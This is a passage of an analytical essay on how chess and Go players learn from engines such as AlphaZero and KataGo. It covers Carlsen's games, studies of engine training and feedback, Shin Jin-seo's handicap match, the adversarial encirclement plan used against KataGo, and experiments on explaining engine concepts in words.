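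In a game against Wesley So, Carlsen copied a pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero had found for Black. AlphaZero had played it in a training game that began from a prescribed position, and the sacrifice was its best option in a position it rated poorly. A player who learned only that AlphaZero had chosen the move might wrongly conclude that AlphaZero rated the opening highly.

Players can easily miss one of these ideas, as another game shows. Two months before the game in Stavanger, Mamedyarov, playing Black against Carlsen, could have advanced his rook's pawn to h3, next to the white king. He chose the traditional plan of building pressure along the h-file, and Carlsen held the draw. Neither the live commentary nor the press conference mentioned the pawn advance, although *Game Changer* had been out since January. Stockfish rated the move poorly at first, then rated the position as equal. Nielsen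 thinks AlphaZero would probably have played it, but this is his judgement, not an AlphaZero calculation.

### Memory, ideas and judgement

Accounts like Carlsen's can refer to three different changes. A player may memorise AlphaZero's opening moves, or may adopt a strategic idea, such as restricting the opponent's king with a rook's pawn, and use it in other openings. A player may also make better decisions in unfamiliar positions generally, including those where none of the ideas AlphaZero often uses applies.

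Carlsen's win against Maxim Matlakov in late 2019 shows how the three can mix in one game. Carlsen chose an opening in which White gives up a pawn, and advanced his h-pawn earlier than players had when the opening was fashionable in 2007. AlphaZero had done the same against Stockfish, so Carlsen could have memorized these moves. Matlakov then put his queen on a different square than Stockfish had, so Carlsen could no longer repeat AlphaZero's game move for move.

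Carlsen still followed AlphaZero's plan. He protected his central pawn and let Black create a protected passed pawn, a pawn that another pawn defends and no enemy pawn can stop. Players normally try to avoid allowing this, but it gives White time to improve his pieces. On move 21, Carlsen moved a knight to c5. Nielsen calls this the right plan with the wrong execution, because a surprising bishop move to c7 would have given White a huge initiative. Both players later missed strong moves before Carlsen won.

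The game suggests that Carlsen had adopted a strategic idea but still didn't find the best way to carry it out. Even the evidence that he had adopted it is uncertain, because his team may have analysed Matlakov's queen move before the game. The moves alone don't show where his preparation ended. Clock times would help, since players usually play prepared moves quickly.

### Did AlphaZero change elite chess?

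In their 2022 paper "AlphaZero Ideas", Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's appearance as an outside shock and study the play of world-class experts before and after it. They conclude that the player with the highest classical rating in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and that other players may have done so too. They emphasise the advance of the h-pawn, according to the economist Tyler Cowen's blog post on the paper, also titled *AlphaZero Ideas* (Marginal Revolution, 2022).

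One player's record is only limited evidence for a change like this. As an invented example, suppose Carlsen pushed a pawn to h6 in 6 of 60 games before AlphaZero and in 12 of 60 afterwards. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. The count also depends on which openings he and his opponents chose, since some offer far more opportunities for the advance. All leading players saw AlphaZero's games at the same time, so a rise in everyone's games could come from AlphaZero or from another new influence.

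A better count would include only positions in which the h-pawn advance was possible and an engine rated it as reasonable. Researchers could then compare the advance with strategic ideas that AlphaZero didn't make famous. If AlphaZero's ideas became more common after December 2017 and the others didn't, its games would be the likely cause. If the advance also became more common in openings that AlphaZero hadn't played, memorised moves would be a less likely explanation.

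Cowen accepts that AlphaZero contributed some ideas, including the h-pawn advance, occasional queen moves to the corner, and renewed respect for older openings such as the Queen's Gambit. But he thinks these account for very little of the improvement in chess. He expects larger gains from finding talented players through the internet, practicing more online, and studying endgames with ordinary engines. Carlsen didn't lose a game in 2019, and Cowen doubts that AlphaZero had much to do with it.

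Cowen offers no measurements, so his ranking is only an informed opinion. He is right, though, that using a new idea isn't the same as playing better. Nielsen reports five games in which Carlsen used AlphaZero's ideas. Carlsen beat Matlakov and Alexander Grischuk and drew the other three. One of the draws, against So, was a tie-break game in which a draw was enough for Black. Five selected games are too few to show whether these ideas made him stronger.

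### Chess computers as training partners

Machines can also improve people's play by giving them practice, even without teaching them new ideas. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, points out that learning normally requires immediate feedback, and that books, lectures and even coaching may not be enough when success depends on how other people respond. Practicing with a partner helps, but good partners are scarce.

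In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied whether early chess computers filled this gap. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition gives smaller figures of over 20,000 players and 500,000 games. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. According to INSEAD Knowledge, microchip shortages kept them out of the Soviet Union, and they spread there only after 1989.

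The researchers estimated the benefit of chess computers by comparing how much the two groups improved. If Western players had gained 30 rating points over some period and Soviet players 10, for example, the estimated benefit would be 20 points. They found that Western players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and that players in the Soviet Union and its successor states caught up somewhat after 1989.

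The catch-up alone is weak evidence, because the end of the Cold War changed much besides the supply of chess computers, including players' ability to travel and meet new opponents. But a technical limitation made the early machines more useful opponents for a person playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. This difference is better evidence, because easier travel or better coaching wouldn't obviously produce it.

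Two further findings fit the idea that the machines served as practice partners. Players with few chess events nearby benefited more, and only players weaker than the machines available at the time improved. The best engines are now stronger than every human player, so this requirement no longer excludes anyone.

Players with access to chess computers became less successful at exploiting their human opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the machines' consistency. A computer doesn't get tired and lose a piece through inattention, so people who train against one get less practice at punishing such mistakes. Someone who trains only against a superhuman player may therefore become better at chess in general but worse at exploiting human mistakes.

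### Engine feedback on Lichess

An engine can also review a finished game and show how much each move gained or lost. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied this feedback on Lichess, where it is free. They collected 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots, with up to 50 games per person. Lichess records whether someone requested an analysis but not who, so they chose games against bots, where the requester was almost certainly the human player.

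Players requested an analysis for 15% of the games. They were about twice as likely to do so after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%), although losses presumably offer more to learn from. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses.

Riedl and Bogert then measured each player's accuracy in later games on Lichess's scale from 0 to 100. The average was 88, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Each analysed loss was associated with an increase of 0.05 points, and each analysed win with a decrease of 0.05. When they corrected for the possibility that motivated players both seek more feedback and improve faster, the average effect was zero.

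This correction requires a variable that affects whether people use the feature but doesn't otherwise affect how well they play. The researchers used two such variables: whether a player had ever used the analysis before, and how many games other people analysed that day. The first is questionable because keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so the correction may not properly separate the effect of motivation from the effect of learning. The study also follows people for a short time. Those who reached 50 games took 53 days on average, and a strategic idea may take longer to affect someone's play.

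Before any correction, stronger players gained 0.037 accuracy points per analysis and weaker players gained 0.021. If these gains kept adding up, 50 analyses would give a stronger player 1.85 points and a weaker player 1.05. The difference of 0.8 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the skill gap would widen slowly. By contrast, Gaessler and Piezunka found that weaker players benefited more from chess computers, which narrowed the gap.

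The two results are compatible because the machines helped in different ways. The owner of a chess computer plays against it and has to respond to a new problem on every move. A player can skim an engine's analysis without working out why the engine prefers another move, and stronger players may be better at working this out.

To see how engine feedback affects variety, Riedl and Bogert also measured the diversity of openings during the 15 days before and after 42 major updates to Lichess. Diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates that concerned the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. With 30-day windows, the fall after the analysis updates was 0.27.

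The researchers conclude that engine feedback reduces variety. This is plausible, and professional Go players' corner patterns also became less varied after engines arrived. But the evidence on Lichess is indirect. The researchers counted an update as related to the analysis feature if its release notes contained the word "analysis", so they may have included minor changes that had little effect on what players learned. The 15-day result is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

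### More draws at the same ratings

Tournament results are a much larger record of chess since neural-network engines became widely available. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million classical games from March 2015 to November 2023. Draws rose from about 24% of games before the Covid pandemic to 28% afterwards, while players' ratings hardly changed. Stronger players draw more often, so the later results resembled those of higher-rated players.

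Stable ratings don't rule out a general improvement, because ratings depend only on results against other rated players. If everyone improves equally, nobody's rating rises. Extra draws have little effect on ratings if they replace wins and losses about equally, because a player scores one point in total from two draws, the same as from a win and a loss.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated which earlier rating R* would have produced the same results as a rating R after the pandemic:

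R* = 559.9 + 0.792R

A rating of 2000 corresponds to about 2144 before the pandemic, and 1700 corresponds to about 1906. Taken at face value, these figures mean that weaker players improved more. Although fitted only to draws, the formula also explains over 90% of the changes in White's and Black's wins. But more draws necessarily mean fewer wins for one side or both, so only the way that decrease is split between White and Black tests the formula further.

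The share of draws also rose by 4 percentage points among pairs of players who had met with the same colours both before and after the pandemic, so the change isn't explained only by who returned to tournaments.

The researchers suggest that the cause was Stockfish's switch to a neural network in version 12, released in September 2020. Before then, players sometimes doubted engines' judgement in slow, strategic positions. The researchers argue that the new engine largely removed that doubt, so players could concentrate on understanding its recommendations.

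The timing is consistent with the engine having an effect, but the pandemic makes that effect impossible to isolate. Tournaments had mostly stopped, and many people played online instead. A player who practised online for a year would return stronger than their official rating suggested, even without a better engine. Players may also have become more willing to agree to draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove acknowledge that they can't distinguish the engine's effect from that of other lasting changes in behaviour, because they have no data on moves, openings or engine use.

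Before the pandemic, the draw rate was nearly flat from 2015 to early 2020, although AlphaZero's first games appeared in 2017 and *Game Changer* in 2019. If AlphaZero's published games made ordinary tournament players better, the effect was too small to appear in the draw rate. Professional Go players' moves likewise improved little until they could consult an open engine. But most of the chess players were rated well below grandmaster level, and draw rates are a crude measure, so Carlsen and a few others could have learned a great deal without affecting them.

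Better memory alone can also lead to more draws. If two players both know a long sequence that leads to an equal position, they may draw without making better decisions of their own. The results therefore can't show which of the three changes took place.

### Shuffled starting positions

*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports that the first 15 to 20 moves of a top-level game often follow sequences that players have analysed in depth. Worries about memorisation are much older than engines. The Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed random starting positions in 1792, and the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced Chess960 in 1996.

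The shuffle must put the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. These rules allow 960 starting positions, including the usual one. If the organisers choose at random, a player who prepares for one position can use that work in only about 0.1% of games. The International Chess Federation added Chess960 to its laws in 2008 and began sanctioning world championships in 2019. The Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Tour has since brought the variant more attention.

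Shuffling the starting pieces removes most of the value of memorised openings but not White's advantage of moving first. Barthelemy had Stockfish evaluate all 960 starting positions and found an average advantage of 0.33 pawns for White, compared with 0.28 in the usual position. White was ahead in 959 of the 960. The estimates for the most extreme positions are unreliable. In one, White's advantage fell from 0.81 pawns to about 0.5 when Stockfish searched further.

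For research on learning, shuffled games could help separate memory from judgement. If players have only memorised openings with engines, their moves should have improved in standard chess but not in Chess960. If they have learned strategic ideas or make better decisions in general, their moves should have improved in both. (A chess network that had learned from standard games played almost like an amateur in Chess960, so strength in familiar positions doesn't guarantee the result.)

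Such a comparison has to allow for differences in difficulty. Barthelemy measures the difficulty of a move by the gap Δ between the engine's best two options, in hundredths of a pawn:

S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

Two equally good moves give S = 1 bit, and a gap of 30 between them gives about 0.07 bits. The total over the first ten moves by each side ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 bits across starting positions, and standard chess is close to the average.

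Barthelemy finds that people think longer when this total is higher, so it partly reflects how hard the choice feels. But it is highest when two moves are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the player chooses. A study of learning should therefore measure how much each move reduces the player's winning chances, and compare games that start from the same positions.

To separate strategic ideas from general judgement, researchers could then divide the Chess960 positions into two groups, one where the engine recommends a plan that AlphaZero made famous, such as restricting the king with a rook's pawn, and one where it recommends something else. If players had improved only in the first group, they would have learned particular ideas. Similar improvement in both groups would suggest that their general judgement had improved.

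## Two tests of machine-taught players against KataGo

Players who have learned from engines can also test their knowledge by playing against one. In July 2026, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. News reports in 2023 said the American amateur Kellin Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo using a plan that another program had discovered. It is much easier to tell what Pelrine had learned and how much it helped, because he had learned one specific plan, while Shin had absorbed a broad style over years of training with engines.

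### How professionals train with engines

Nearly all professionals now study with engines, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*. The usual display marks the engine's best move with a blue spot. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), an interview after the match, Shin says that leading players have memorised most of these blue spots. He also uses the engine to find where people tend to go wrong and where he does. He studies his opponents the same way, and because they study him too, he prepares to be hard to predict.

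Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin chooses the engine's preferred move more than 37% of the time. The professional average is 28.5%, according to the blog Live in the Future. This average is lower than the 40% that Minkyu Shin (a researcher, not the player) and colleagues found for professionals' first 60 moves, presumably because it covers whole games.

Even top players, including Shin, don't understand all of the engine's moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quotes in the forum post *Article*. Shin thinks that memorising blindly is the wrong approach, and that players who can work the engine's ideas into their own style get the best results. His rivals study with the same engines, so he must be doing something better than they are, but that could include memorising more.

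### The handicap and the 20-second limit

The match marked ten years since Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo. Lee had played on even terms, but Shin played Black with two handicap stones, placed before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse explains to Lantz, in *go lives*, that White also received only half a point for moving second, when about 7.5 would be fair. Black therefore had an extra move plus the usual advantage of moving first, together worth about 18.5 points.

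Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose this handicap himself because he considered an even game unwinnable and thought three stones would make him the favourite. In practice before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and had never won with two. Accounts of his later practice conflict. Before the match, Kyunghyang Shinmun quoted him as saying that he had started to win more games, but in the later interview he says that he had never won with two stones, even against weaker versions of KataGo.

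The broadcast showed Shin with a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game, but that figure assumed he would play as well as an engine. Morse estimates that FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals when giving them the same two-stone handicap.

Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, enough to examine about 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin thought this was enough for KataGo to find its best move every time. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that the organisers also didn't let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

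Another setting may have mattered more. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, which it learned by playing against copies of itself that were allowed less search. In this mode it chooses more aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse believes that the organisers reduced this setting for the match. If so, KataGo would have played mostly as if against an equal, which is a poor way to make up 18 points against a weaker player. Shin said afterwards that KataGo didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind.

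### Three games

Shin planned to avoid fights. Before the match, he put his chances at under 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if he could reach the late stages quietly (류 2026, *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*). He also thought engines had clearly improved people's openings, but that middlegame fights still depended on a player's own judgement.

The plan failed on KataGo's second move of the first game. KataGo approached Shin's stone in the upper-right corner from three spaces away, which people rarely do. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him, and defended too much. He then felt he had to catch up and became too aggressive. On move 103 he tried to separate two groups of white stones, which gave KataGo the lead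 for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower-right corner, and Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

The odd move showed a weakness of memorised preparation, since Shin had no prepared answer to a move he considered slightly inferior. But one point was a small part of his head start. He lost the game much later, in the kind of fight he had wanted to avoid.

In the second game, memorisation worked very well. KataGo invaded the lower-right corner at the 3-3 point, an opening idea that AlphaGo had made popular, and Shin steered the game into the longest and most complicated of the standard continuations. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence ran to 53 moves, took about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. (Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting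 the sequence, which is compatible with Shin choosing the long version.)

Less open space gave KataGo fewer chances to catch up. Morse adds that professionals still make mistakes in this sequence after years of study, so it would normally suit a player who needs complications. But KataGo's choice of moves does not account for an opponent who may have memorised the correct replies, and Shin had learned them from engines.

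Later in the game, Shin broke his own rule and cut a large white group in two. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point in the fight that followed, but he won by 4.5 points. In the interview, he says he was seven or eight points ahead as the middle game ended, but played forcefully because he couldn't tell how good his position was. He says he would have played more safely if he had known.

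This fits Morse's view that Shin was at least as good as KataGo at working out sequences of moves in this match, but that KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see that two lines were both good for him without knowing which was better. If Morse is right, the world's best player still can't evaluate positions nearly as well as an engine, despite years of using one that displays its evaluation of every position.

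The third game was much calmer. KataGo opened differently again, and Shin concentrated on territory. In the upper-right corner he knowingly accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. The commentator Park Jung-sang praises this choice in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. By about move 80, Shin had a large area from the top of the board to the centre. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

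Subtracting each result from the 18.5-point head start shows how much ground Shin lost overall.

| Game | Moves | Result | Net points lost by Shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | 245 | Resigned, 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 2 (19 July) | 290 | Won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 (21 July) | 221 | Won by 11.5 | 7 |

In the third game, Shin made about 110 moves and lost an average of only 0.06 points on each, or about seven points in total. Morse points out that this is roughly the value of moving first, so in theory Shin could have kept an even game close if White had received no compensation. Morse doesn't believe this, with good reason. Shin was far ahead, so he could play simple moves, and KataGo apparently did little to make them difficult. In an even game he would have to take more risks, and he thinks he would have a poor chance in the resulting fights.

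### How little three games can measure

Park said that if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. He may be right. Before the match, some analysts thought a person might need six stones, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo has often beaten professionals who had three or four. But the match can't confirm his claim, because there is no modern champion who never trained with an engine to compare Shin with, and no professional from before AlphaGo played this version of KataGo under these conditions.

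The result is also too small to fix Shin's own level. Two wins in three games give a 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning a game that runs from about 9% to 99%. If his chance had been 10% per game, as in an average professional's games against FineArt, he would have won at least two with a probability of

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So Shin probably did better than professionals usually do in those online games, but they play casually, with one minute per move, against a different engine. Shin had five hours and a large cash prize to play for, and had prepared for this opponent for at least a month. He also used what he knew about KataGo's habits, telling Seoul Shinmun that he had planned to exploit the fact that it only plays blue spots. Some of his success may therefore come from a few weeks of practice with this handicap rather than from ten years of learning about Go.

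Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his win didn't compare with Lee's single victory over AlphaGo in an even game.

The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year. According to Morse, they plan to make KataGo stronger next time by turning its handicap mode on and letting it search during the opponent's turn. This should make for a good contest, but it would hide any improvement by the human player. Measuring improvement would require the same version of KataGo with the same settings each time, and many more games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the human win rate from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 59 games before and 59 after.

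### The plan that Pelrine learned

Pelrine co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the study that found KataGo's weakness. The team trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own side's moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

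The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play on the board.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere, although an ordinary player would see the danger. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses so many stones that it can't recover. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays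 above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

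Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to the American Go Association. He studied the adversary's game records until he could carry out the plan himself. On the Go server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Pelrine described the plan to the Financial Times as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, Mezha.Media reports.

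### Later versions of KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the encirclement was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions of KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, still using a slightly different form of the encirclement.

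Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. KataGo had continued to train on such positions, but a new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move. In each of nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo to resist an adversary, then trained the adversary to beat it again. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. However, a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 continuations per move.

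As a third defence, the researchers trained a Go program that uses a transformer. It had the same weakness, so KataGo's convolutional network can't be the only cause. They suspect self-play, because games between programs with the same blind spot are unlikely to expose it.

A human expert could also use the newer attacks. The variants look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but each time KataGo learned to handle one, another still worked. Tseng and colleagues' tests end in May 2024 and don't show whether the KataGo that Shin played had the same weakness. Reports of his three games describe ordinary fighting and territorial play.

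### A style and a single plan

Pelrine's result is strong evidence of transfer. He won 14 of 15 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval for his win rate of about 68% to almost 100%. An amateur playing ordinary Go would have virtually no chance against KataGo, so we don't need a control group to show that the plan made the difference. It is also easy to check whether he carried out the plan by seeing whether the ring formed and he captured it.

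Pelrine learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. He and others understood the idea well enough to adapt it to other engines, which the program that discovered it mostly couldn't do. That adversary had not trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when the engine examined 100,000 continuations per move, and other people later used encirclements to beat ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

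But the plan made Pelrine better at beating engines with this weakness, not at Go in general, because human opponents notice that their ring is in danger. If human and machine knowledge are drawn as two overlapping circles, as Been Kim does, the fact that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group lies only in the human circle, since KataGo lacked it. People learned from the adversary that KataGo lacked this knowledge and how to exploit the gap.

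Shin's knowledge is the opposite in most respects. It should help him against anyone, in many kinds of position, but nobody can list what it consists of or say which of his moves he owes to it. The exception is the 53-move sequence, which came from engine study and which he played correctly. It helped him win, but it required less understanding than any other part of his play.

### An engine that can be wrong

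Professionals had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program found it. The positions must be rare in ordinary games, so they can hardly have distorted KataGo's average scores for millions of professional moves. But a player who studied one of these positions with KataGo would have seen a 99% chance of winning for the side about to lose.

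The usual ways of checking an engine would not have helped much. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but even searching ten million continuations per move didn't remove the weakness. A second engine might have made the same mistake, because several strong engines share the weakness. The best check was to play the position out or count the empty points around the ring. Morse describes an online community of players who now collect positions that KataGo misjudges, often complicated ones where a group's survival is in question, so that KataGo can train on them.

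A captured group is an unusually clear error. Professionals mostly learn subtler things from KataGo, for example that one corner pattern is worth half a point more than another. If KataGo were wrong about that, no single game would show it, and the players best able to notice the error have trained on KataGo's evaluations for years.

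## Whether looking inside a network teaches more than studying its moves

Shin Jin-seo learned from the moves and evaluations that engines displayed, and Pelrine learned from another program's game records. Neither had to look at a network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, but only to choose which positions to show grandmasters, who then studied ordinary lines of moves. Other researchers have tried to put what engines know into words. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have given similar players equal time with each of these kinds of material and compared how much they learned. Several recent experiments make parts of that comparison.

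### One position taught in three ways

In one position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, AlphaZero retreats White's queen with 37. Qc1, where most players would attack Black's king by capturing on h5 with the rook.

A player who studies the engine's output sees this move, an estimate of White's chances and the expected continuation. In that continuation, Black replies with a king move. After 38. Re1, White brings the other rook to c2 and the bishop to a4. The pawn push 42. e5 then attacks Black's queen, and White's bishop captures on c6. Black's queen recaptures, and White plays 44. Nb3, which attacks Black's rook and opens the c-file for White's rook to attack the queen. If Black plays 37…Qe5 instead of the king move, White's queen goes to c4 and captures on c6 two moves later. A careful player would notice that White targets c6 in both lines. With an engine, the player could also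 try the rook capture, or change the position slightly and see whether the retreat still works. But the output doesn't show which features of the position matter, or in which other positions a similar retreat would be right.

A player who studies a concept vector's prototypes gets the same move and lines, plus other positions in which the vector favours AlphaZero's choice. If White abandons an attack in several of them, the common idea may be to switch to the other side of the board, but it may be a different idea if several have a weak point on the c-file. The player has to work out the idea without a name for it. Prototypes also show only where a concept applies, so the player doesn't see similar positions in which the idea would fail.

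A written explanation might be that the attack on the king no longer wins by itself, so White should bring the queen and a rook to the c-file and go after c6. This takes seconds to read and suggests when to use the idea again, but it leaves out most of the moves, including 42. e5, which drives Black's queen from d6. It is also only one reading of AlphaZero's lines, and the network may have favoured the retreat for another reason.

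### What a concept vector adds

A vector can group positions that nobody knew belonged together. People who search AlphaZero's games by hand collect patterns they can recognise, such as the advance of the rook's pawn. Schut and colleagues consider this a bias, because people are then viewing the machine's knowledge through human concepts. A vector sorts positions by the network's activations, so it could group the 37. Qc1 position with an opening position that looks nothing like it. If both call for the same idea, a player could learn something from the pair that neither position shows alone. The weaker network's improvement on unseen prototypes suggests such groups can be useful, at least to a student with the same design as its teacher.

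However, a group of puzzles only helps someone who can work out what the puzzles have in common. If the grandmasters couldn't, they would have learned just as much from the same puzzles in random order. Researchers can also choose instructive positions using only a network's outputs. They could look for positions where a network that predicts human moves rates AlphaZero's move as unlikely, and the position before 37. Qc1 would probably be among them. Professional Go players improved their openings using only the outputs of engines, which they could consult about any position.

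A fair test would give three groups of players the same number of AlphaZero's solutions and the same study time. The first group would study surprising positions chosen from outputs, the second would study prototypes sorted into labelled sets, one for each vector, and the third would study the same prototypes shuffled and without labels. Everyone would then take the same test, with new positions from both sources. If the labelled sets worked better than the shuffled prototypes, the grouping would be useful. If the shuffled prototypes worked better than the surprising positions, the vectors would be a better way to choose examples. The researchers would need about 385 answers per group, or 16 players attempting 24 puzzles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 50%. Strong club players could take part, so this would be much easier to organise than another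 study of world champions.

### Moves with and without words

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the study that taught forks and pins with and without explanations, comes closest to comparing moves with words. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, then tried up to five more without help. In one puzzle, the empty explanation was that the move was the most advantageous, and the useful one was that a pawn would fork the king and rook. The researchers scored each puzzle as

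score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so a player who needs two moves and 30 seconds gets 1/√60, or 0.129. On the test puzzles, players who had read useful explanations averaged 0.129. Those who had seen only moves averaged 0.110, and those with empty explanations 0.102. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts, mainly to remove unfinished puzzles and guesswork, but the share was nearly the same in each group.

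Helpful verbal explanations may therefore teach beginners more than moves alone, but the study is too small to establish this. All the groups were about equally satisfied, so asking learners how satisfied they are is a poor substitute for testing them. Forks and pins are also standard tactics that the researchers could explain themselves, whereas nobody can yet explain a concept found only in an engine.

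Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, compared how well players, mostly language models, solved chess puzzles when given a written plan, a small tree of moves or only the names of the puzzle's themes. They built the tree from Stockfish's best moves and its answers to the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn, and a language model turned the tree into the written plan. At each turn of a player's attempt, they tried three replies by the opponent and continued with the one the player handled worst, so a plan that covered only the main line would do badly.

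Across 100 puzzles, written plans led to better play than no help, but the raw tree usually helped more. Concept names alone typically added little. This makes sense for a position like the one with 37. Qc1, where a player told to use the c-file would still have to find 38. Re1 and 42. e5. Cui and colleagues also found written plans promising for human players, though they warn against using language models as stand-ins for people.

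In this experiment, each plan described the puzzle the player was about to solve, so a player could follow it without learning anything for the next puzzle. The tree of moves did best, but it would be useless in a position it doesn't cover. A plan written in words could do better in a test on new positions, because words can express a general idea.

### Chess commentary guided by concept vectors

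Training a language model on chess writing has not been enough to produce good explanations. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested an older program trained on human comments. Its comments, such as "Black moves his queen to a safe square", were about as accurate as people's but gave almost no information. ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess material, solved only 12% of puzzles that required checkmate in one move, compared with 56% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o.

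Jaechang Kim's team combined GPT-4o with Leela Chess Zero to explain chess moves. They had Stockfish 8 score 200,000 positions on 21 familiar concepts, such as king safety and passed pawns. For each concept, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 5% of positions and found a direction in the last layer before Leela's outputs that separated the two sets. They then measured how much a move changed each concept's score and gave GPT-4o the concepts whose scores changed most, along with an engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board.

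Five strong amateurs rated the comments on 50 moves. Correctness and completeness run from 0 to 1.

| Source of comments | Correctness | Completeness | Errors about illegal moves or missing pieces | Errors about long-term advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28% | 26% |
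| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 20% | 28% |

The concepts made the comments more accurate and more informative, but they didn't reduce errors about long-term advantages, the kind of advantage that 37. Qc1 is meant to produce. The method would probably do poorly on that move because it compares the positions just before and after a single move, while AlphaZero's plan takes several moves to develop. None of the 21 concepts represents switching an attack to the other side of the board.

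The vectors classified unseen positions with an average accuracy of 91%, so Leela's network contains the information. The researchers tested only extreme cases, which probably made classification easier than in the tests where Lomasov and colleagues found that accuracy fell in late layers. But as with other probes, this accuracy doesn't show that Leela chose a move because of the concept.

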